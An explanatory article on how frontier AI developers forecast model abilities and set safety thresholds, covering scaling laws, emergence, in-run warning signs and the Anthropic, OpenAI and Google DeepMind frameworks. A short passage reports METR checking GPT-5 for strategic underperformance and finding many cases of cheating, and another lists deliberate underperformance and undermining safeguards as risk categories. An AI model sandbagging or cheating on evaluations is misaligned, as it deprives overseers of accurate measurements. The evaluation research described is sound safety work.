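# How frontier AI developers plan safety work before they know what a training run will produce

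## Why safety work has to start before a model's abilities are known

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Today they are large language models, which produce text and computer code and can work through long tasks on a computer with little help. The companies with the best-documented safety plans are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

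A training run produces a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its training tasks. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy. The developer settles on the chips, data, staff and budget before a run begins, but staff discover the model's abilities by testing what the run produced. If the model has a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with building a biological weapon, the developer needs safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the risk from the model. Some safeguards take longer to build than the model does, so work on them has to begin before anyone knows whether or when the ability will appear.

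### From trial runs to release

Before the training run that produces a named model, a company does a long period of research. It experiments at various scales, generates synthetic training data, checks which ideas work and trains models that it never releases, as Denain and Wu explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Engineers often call the preparatory runs "derisking runs", according to the research institute Epoch AI. These runs show the developer how results improve as models grow, and it can extrapolate with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate the size of a run to its results, but it cannot test the large model until that model has been trained.

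Next comes pretraining, in which the model receives a vast amount of text and, at each point, predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI reports using trillions of tokens for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it gives away. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this stage as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other methods as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. During pretraining, engineers mainly watch the prediction error. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team preferred it to scores on set tasks, according to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools.

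During training, the software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. These protect the run against hardware faults and give safety staff something to test. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so testers may need special prompts or a little extra training to find out what it can do. Their results also describe only that checkpoint, and the model may still have weeks of training left.

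In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Much of the work is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model earns rewards for good results on tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. Staff can now measure the model's success on realistic tasks and examine its behaviour as well as its skill.

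A developer's own staff and systems often start using a model before the public can. This internal deployment exposes the model to longer and messier work than most tests contain. After release, a very large number of people can use the model, and some will try things that no test designer thought of. Developers therefore have the most evidence about a model's abilities when they have mostly lost the chance to prepare for them.

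### Loss, capability and effective compute

Engineers call the prediction error the loss. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, they take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss over *N* tokens is the average of the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

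Capability means what the model can do, such as find a flaw in a program or plan a laboratory procedure. Loss and capability are related, but nobody can reliably convert one into the other. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarizes Pachocki's figures, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for the correct token rose from roughly 37% to 40% and then 47%. Those increases look modest, and one could not infer from them that the last model would produce new mathematics. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale.

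Post-training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect it at all. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to its tokenizer, the tool that cuts text into tokens. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is safer because both models came after that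 change. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But a safety plan that relied on loss alone would have missed most of the capability gains at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025.

Developers also need to measure how far they have scaled up a model. Effective compute does this by adjusting raw computation for better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, with a plausible range of two to six. At the threefold rate, a developer who repeats last year's run with this year's methods, on the same chips and for the same time, triples its effective compute. Developers can use an increase in effective compute as a trigger for new tests, but it doesn't predict what the new model will be able to do.

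### The mismatch of lead times

Frontier training runs last months. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, says outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. This is thin evidence, but it fits the longer record. Epoch AI studied 38 models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake them.

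Frontier training runs are also expensive. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs of 2024, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on computing for research and development that year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the costliest single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Some well-known models cost less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions, according to a note from Anthropic to the writer Ethan Mollick, reproduced in Willison (2025). But Epoch AI found that costs across 45 frontier models grew 2.4 times a year. Anthropic's total expense for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which covers far more than any one run, was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows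 $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Estimates of training cost like Epoch AI's consist largely of hardware depreciation over the length of the run, and hardware loses value whether or not it is in use. Pausing a run partway to wait for a safeguard therefore saves little money.

Anthropic's (2026) account of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes dates that help estimate how long safeguards take to develop. In September 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-3, a package of protections aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. The package includes filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic switched it on in May 2025, twenty months later. That figure is better read as an upper limit on development time, since the models of 2023 did not need such protection and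 some of the interval was probably spent waiting.

Securing model weights can take even longer. Anthropic cites a RAND report on the level of security that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community, so a developer could not reach it by hurrying during a four-month training run.

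To learn whether a model helps people do dangerous biology, researchers have to watch people attempt laboratory work with and without it. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

If a safeguard takes twelve months to build and a training run takes four, staff must start on the safeguard eight months before the run begins to have it ready when the run ends. At that point, they have evidence only from trial runs and older models. If they wait until a checkpoint shows the dangerous ability halfway through the run, the safeguard won't be ready until ten months after the run ends. A new ability can also emerge in less time than the safeguard takes to build. OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o, with pretraining of about the same quality.

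A developer can prevent customers from misusing a finished model by withholding it until the safeguard is ready, but this lets competitors release first. It also does little to prevent theft, because the weights exist as soon as training produces them. Starting safety work early has a different risk, since staff may build the wrong safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

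All three companies have written policies for this situation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy first, in September 2023, to address risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. OpenAI (2023) published a first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December that year to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. It wanted the forecasts to give it lead time on safety and security measures. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) write in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that it aims to identify future capabilities that could cause severe harm and put mechanisms in place to detect and mitigate them, with tests frequent enough to give notice before a model reaches a dangerous level.

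### Three ways to be surprised

The simplest surprise is an expected ability that arrives early. The developer has described the danger and perhaps designed the safeguard, but has scheduled the work too late. Progress has sped up at least twice in recent years. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI found that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast from April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. Pretraining sped up later, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's figures written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, but from February it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

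The cause is disputed. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. These explanations matter a good deal for predicting 2027, but they would not have helped a safety team that had set its deadlines by the earlier trend.

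A model can also turn out to have an ability that its developer never listed. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat windows. By 2026 they browsed the web, ran code, operated computers and acted over many steps, and each new ability had brought new risks. Setting an earlier deadline does not help with an unlisted ability, because the developer has no test for it and no safeguard in preparation. The developer has to discover it through staff who notice something odd in daily use or through signs of misuse after release.

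Tests can also miss an ability that developers thought to look for. Often the cause is poor elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. OpenAI planned for this in 2023 by testing versions of a model that it had specially trained for the misuse in question, with no protections in place. A model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could mislead. METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating. That conclusion depended on the written reasoning and OpenAI's answers being reliable, and METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

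A missed ability is the most dangerous of these surprises, because the developer has a test result that seems to justify going ahead. If someone discovers the ability months after release, it can seem to have appeared suddenly, even if the model has had it since the middle of training. Staff can find out when it first appeared by testing saved checkpoints with better elicitation.

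## Forecasting what a run will produce

Small trial runs let a developer forecast a large model's loss with some confidence. A safety team needs to know what the model will be able to do, such as whether it could break into a company's network, and most of the difficulty is in predicting those abilities from the loss.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law for loss usually has this form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

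C is the amount of training compute, and L(C) is the loss after training with that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because writers can choose among several plausible next words. The rest is the reducible loss, and the positive numbers A and α describe how fast it shrinks as compute increases. If α is 0.05, using ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, removing about 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains.

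Jared Kaplan and colleagues made such laws a standard tool with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which some trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. To forecast a large run, a team fixes the design of the network, the mix of data, and the rules for adjusting the settings as the model grows. It then trains a series of small models, each with several times more compute than the one before. Next, it finds the values of E, A and α that best fit the models' final losses. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss falls along a straight line, and the team extends this line to the compute it plans to use. If the largest of the small runs uses a thousandth of that compute, the whole series uses well under 1% of it.

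The fitted numbers describe one training recipe and change when the recipe improves, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed. It found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. The paper's Chinchilla model outperformed a model four times as large that was trained with about the same compute.

Small runs can also mislead developers about a new method's value. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some methods help little or even do harm at small scale and become valuable only in large runs. In its hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A team that relied on the small-run figure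 would expect too little from the large model. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure the progress of their algorithms every few months, which would give them regular chances to correct the error.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known public demonstration of such forecasting in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, the team predicted the model's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It based the prediction on models trained with the same method and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction used no partial results from the GPT-4 run and was very close to the actual loss.

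The team also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs, extrapolating from models trained with up to a thousandth of its compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of Python problems with automatic tests. The average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) roughly followed a power law, though the pass rate itself doesn't. The team sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. GPT-4's result on the third-easiest group, the published example, was close to the prediction. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest problems.

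This method works only if the small models succeed at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and restricted the analysis to problems that every model in the series had solved at least once in many attempts. Safety teams, however, often worry about abilities that no small model has shown.

One task, Hindsight Neglect, broke the trend. In this task, a model reads about a bet and must judge whether taking it was wise, without being swayed by a lucky outcome. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on it as they got larger. Extending that pattern would have led to a prediction of a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large runs.

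### The dispute over sudden abilities

By then researchers were arguing about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extending the scores of small models. The paper collected dozens of examples. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores jumped at 13 billion weights.

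Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring method. If a correct answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A researcher who looks only at complete answers therefore sees almost no progress for a long time, followed by a sudden improvement.

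"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities appear to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored. When GPT-3's nearly correct arithmetic answers earned partial credit, scores rose smoothly with model size. A larger set of test questions also showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that counted only the top choice among several options. A harsh enough scoring method also created apparent emergence in image-recognition networks.

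This explains much of the suddenness, but it offers limited reassurance about safety, because all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate for dangerous abilities. An attack on a network either succeeds or fails, and a toxin recipe with one wrong step may be useless. Partial credit can show that a model is getting closer, but someone has to devise the right partial score before the run.

Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used smooth scores. Loss is therefore a better guide than size to when an ability will appear, but researchers still have to find the loss at which it appears by observation.

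Better measurement helps find that point early. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024), Hu, Liu, Han and colleagues measured tiny pass rates by letting small models try a task until they succeeded. They predicted the programming score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model almost exactly before training it. On some other tasks, though, improvement sped up in a way that the ordinary law didn't fit.

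In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear at a smaller scale. They used this shift to estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without the extra training. In some cases, they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times more compute would have the ability.

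Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built scaling laws from about 100 public models, without training any new ones. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from the weaker models.

Researchers now broadly agree that an ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how it is scored, and that more sensitive tests often detect it earlier. They still can't always predict a particular score accurately. In one set of forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model, the predictions came within two percentage points on four standard tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. An error of that size is tolerable in a product plan, but it could mean that a model exceeds a safety limit it was predicted to stay under.

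### From a small error in loss to a large error in ability

A developer can forecast loss accurately and still be uncertain whether a model will have a particular ability. Suppose a developer has fitted E = 1.7 and α = 0.05, and its present model has a reducible loss of 0.30, for a total loss of 2.00. If the next run uses 100 times as much compute, the reducible loss should fall to 0.30 × 100^(−0.05), or about 0.238, giving a predicted total loss of about 1.938.

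Suppose also that the pass rate on a dangerous task depends on loss like this:

pass rate = 1 / (1 + exp(100 × (L − 1.93)))

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% at a loss of 1.93. The numbers come out as follows.

| Invented case | Loss | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present model | 2.000 | 0.1% |
| Next model, as predicted | 1.938 | 31% |
| Next model, if loss is 0.01 higher | 1.948 | 14% |
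| Next model, if loss is 0.01 lower | 1.928 | 55% |

An error of 0.01 in the loss makes the difference here between a task that the model usually fails and one that it usually completes, although most engineers would consider an error of that size, about half of one per cent, a fine result. A slightly wrong exponent has a similar effect. The pass rate would be 20% with α at 0.045 and 43% with α at 0.055.

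The example also makes forecasting easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes the forecaster already knows the shape and position of the curve. A real developer would have to estimate both from models that almost never succeed. At the present pass rate, testers would need about 1,100 attempts on average to see one success. A few hundred attempts would probably yield none, and the team might conclude that the ability was a long way off.

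A planner can still use a forecast like this but should treat it as a range. If a safeguard would be needed at a pass rate of 20%, the range of 14% to 55% is reason enough to start building it.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to forecast

Pretraining uses the same task at every scale, predicting the next token in similar text. In RL, the developer chooses the tasks and how to grade them, and changes both as the model improves, so rewards may not be comparable from one run to the next. RL recipes are also newer than pretraining recipes and change more often.

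RL also depends on what the model can already do, because it strengthens attempts that earn a reward. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen. In the invented example, suppose the model gets eight attempts at each of many similar tasks. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it succeeds at least once on fewer than one task in a hundred, compared with about 95 in a hundred at a pass rate of 31%. A modest fall in pretraining loss can therefore make RL work well on a task where it would otherwise have been useless, and the finished model's pass rate may end up far above 31%.

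Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied how far one can forecast RL itself in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and R_max is the ceiling that the recipe approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. They also found that recipes have different ceilings, and that a recipe that does well at first can level off below one that improves more slowly. A developer who picks a recipe from short trials may therefore pick the wrong one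 and underestimate what RL can do.

The result makes RL look more predictable than it did before. But the forecast covered only the second half of a run, a doubling of compute, while OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues tested the model on new problems of the same kind as its training problems, mostly mathematics, so their curve doesn't predict whether training on mathematics will make a model better at finding flaws in software.

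Released models suggest that gains from RL are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no sign of the 2024 acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. One explanation it considers is that developers had not directed their recent RL at that kind of work. Where progress sped up, the timing doesn't show how much was due to RL, because developers also began letting models use much more computation while answering around the same time.

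The timing also differed between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, that the industry's apparent acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, some months before Claude Mythos Preview departed from the trend in hacking ability. Their rate of improvement then about doubled, as OpenAI's had. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents that help with the company's research, but nostalgebraist suspects it was the same effect of large-scale RL that OpenAI had seen earlier. The data are too sparse to settle the matter, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A switch to large-scale RL gives a company a single, lasting increase in its rate of progress, while help from AI agents could keep raising that rate as the agents improve.

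Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a forecast of pretraining loss would miss. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base versions, the versions before post-training, had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose over time, 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the closed models of the leading companies. If it does, a developer who predicted every pretraining loss perfectly would still have no forecast for about half of the improvement.

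### OpenAI's loss record and the sevenfold acceleration

Until November 2026, outsiders had little information about how the loss of frontier models had changed since GPT-4. Pachocki then published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, partly to propose perplexity as a shared measure for safety limits. OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed set of code from its codebase, before post-training. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and considers it conceivable that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining will come as soon as 2027. Because the company doesn't specify the abilities, a safety team could use the range as a reason to prepare, but not to decide which safeguards to build.

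In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. They excluded OpenAI's newest model, which it has not released, from the fit. The best fit put the break in February 2026, and the second line is about seven times as steep as the first.

A planner would get very different deadlines from the two lines. At the old rate, OpenAI would need roughly three years or more to lower the loss from 0.76, the level of the model that began to produce new mathematics, to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the new rate it would need five or six months, far less than the twenty months between Anthropic defining its ASL-3 protections and activating them.

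The acceleration is surprising given the scaling law. When effective compute grows by the same percentage every year, the law predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly, because each increase removes a fixed share of a shrinking remainder. For loss to fall seven times as fast, either the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute has to increase at least sevenfold under an unchanged law, or the recipe must have improved.

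gw, who attributes the jump to a two-year backlog of research, cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in similar terms. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large run. On this account, OpenAI had plenty of spare computing power and untested ideas when it fixed its pretraining, and used them up in a few quick steps. The steep line would then flatten once the backlog was gone. gw calls this the explanation to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it. Mowshowitz expects the acceleration in capabilities to continue. The record fits both views, since it includes less than a year of data after the break.

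The sevenfold figure has other weaknesses as a basis for planning. Release dates are a poor substitute for training dates, because a company can delay or rush the release of a finished model, and with so few models a shift of a couple of months would change the slope. All the test text is code from a single company. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data, and a larger share could lower the loss on this code by more than it improved the model in general. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss OpenAI got from larger runs and how much from better methods.

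OpenAI points out that a reasoning model can also solve harder problems by writing out its steps, without any fall in its perplexity. Raschka is still fascinated by how well perplexity continues to track models' usefulness in practice. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Nobody can compare the two companies' numbers directly, because differences in tokenizers and test data change the loss.

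These objections matter less within a single company. OpenAI's staff know the compute, data and dates of every run, so they can fit a proper scaling law.

### Warning signs inside a run

Another approach is to look for signs, while the model is still training, that an ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests this on very small networks. Howe requires each forecast to give, in advance, the time at which the ability will appear, with a margin of error, and counts false alarms on runs in which it never appears.

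Howe developed the method on 466 runs that show "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, often much later, learns the general rule. Several promising signals failed on these runs. One gave 10,400 steps of warning on ordinary runs, but its median warning fell to zero when Howe altered the training method. Another seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a new test showed that it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training.

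The main results come from a separate set of 30 small language models, which Howe trained with only their random starting points differing. The ability studied was induction, which means predicting "Marlow" after "Captain" if "Marlow" followed "Captain" earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the simpler component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired induction. An alarm based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the change was practically under way.

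For a blind test, Howe publicly committed to the rule before training new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. Howe then found that the rule failed under some conditions. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. But the warning consistently came about 84% of the way to the point when the ability appeared. A new rule based on this proportion passed another blind test in 5 out of 5 runs.

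False alarms were a more serious problem. Howe built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that had no way to learn induction. The original alarm went off in all ten, but a combined alarm that also required early signs of induction in the model's behaviour went off in none.

Howe's work is careful and reports the predictions that failed along with those that succeeded. It shows that at least one sudden ability has detectable signs before it appears. Howe doesn't claim that the method is ready for frontier models, and there are strong reasons why it isn't. Induction is a simple skill with a known precursor, and nobody has identified a precursor for most of the abilities that worry safety teams. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warns that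 the gap between what models do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

A frontier developer also has only one large run. Howe could measure false alarms by training dozens of tiny models, including some that could never acquire the ability, on a single consumer graphics card. Howe suggests that large companies build their own collections of such blocked runs, which they could do at smaller scales. But they would still have to recalibrate the alarm whenever a new recipe changed the pace of learning, and frontier developers change their recipes often.

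Even a perfectly reliable warning of this kind would leave developers little time. If the 84% proportion held in a 120-day frontier run, the warning for an ability that appeared on the last day would come on about day 101. The remaining 19 days would be enough to arrange more tests or restrict access to the checkpoints, but not to build a safeguard that takes months.

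## Thresholds and promises fixed in advance

A developer can forecast only a range of possible abilities, and a warning during the run leaves too little time to build a safeguard. Developers therefore also decide in advance what they will do if a model turns out to have a certain ability, without predicting when that will happen. These promises are called if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise.

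Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

### The parts of a commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, contains an unusually detailed commitment on weapons of mass destruction.

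Anthropic's staff began with a threat scenario. They had to work out who might use a model to cause harm, by what route, and at which step those people would get stuck without the model's help. In this case, the people have an ordinary scientific education but lack a specialist's skills. The staff also had to argue that they had not overlooked any other scenario that carried substantial risk.

Anthropic named the capability threshold for this scenario CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level of ability if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them.

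Anthropic required its staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even after outsiders improved it with better prompts and tools. If they couldn't, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply the safeguards, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

The required ASL-3 safeguards covered deployment and security. The deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The security safeguards had to protect the model's weights from attackers such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not from state hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic. The company expected this level of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

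Anthropic's chief executive made the decision jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

The last part covers what happens if the safeguards are missing. Anthropic could first use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a topic or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any new model that had become as capable as that one until the security safeguards were ready.

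A commitment binds a developer only if it has all of these parts. In the same policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that might call for stronger safeguards, but it set no threshold and no required safeguard. It promised to consult experts and run tests, possibly after release, but no result from those tests could oblige the company to hold a model back.

### One danger in three policies

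All three companies have a threshold for help with known biological weapons. OpenAI distinguishes two levels of each dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, quotes the definition in full. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the first version of its framework, a model reached the biology level if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop a known biological threat.

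The three definitions describe nearly the same event, but a model could meet one without meeting the others. Anthropic's covers both making and using the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only making it. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, which matters because if testers compared each new model with the best tools of the day, including last year's models, every model might add only a little and none would cross the threshold, even as the total help available to a novice kept growing. Anthropic later used a similar baseline in a threshold for novel weapons, which it measures against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

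None of the definitions contains a number. If 5% of novices in a trial completed a dangerous laboratory procedure without a model and 9% completed it with one, the policies would not settle whether that help was "significant" or "meaningful". The critic of OpenAI's framework similarly complains that the threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them.

The companies' obligations at the threshold also differ. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises that before it deploys a model at High, the model will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical must have them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The critic finds the standard too vague to bind anyone, because OpenAI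 doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Anthropic's ASL-3 requirements were easier to check, since they named the attackers the safeguards had to stop.

OpenAI also narrowed the range of dangers it covers. It now prepares only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or irreversible. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself meet these criteria. Other abilities, such as acting alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, are research categories, for which OpenAI is still developing tests. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes the commitments easier to apply, but it leaves out abilities that nobody yet knows how to test. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, along with "unknown unknowns", the unforeseen dangers it had promised in 2023 to keep looking for.

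### What the policies left blank

The commitments were most detailed for abilities that models had nearly reached. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards and promised to explain them in "a future update". A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop theft by states, and possibly something stronger.

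Anthropic said it would fill these gaps by describing the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. But a company could meet that deadline by describing a safeguard just before the training run, when it would be too late to build it.

A critic noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities, although its own framework required safeguards against them during development. On 18 August 2026, sixteen months after the framework came out, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

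Google DeepMind described graded levels of protection in its first framework without assigning them to particular thresholds. It added recommended security levels for each threshold in February 2025.

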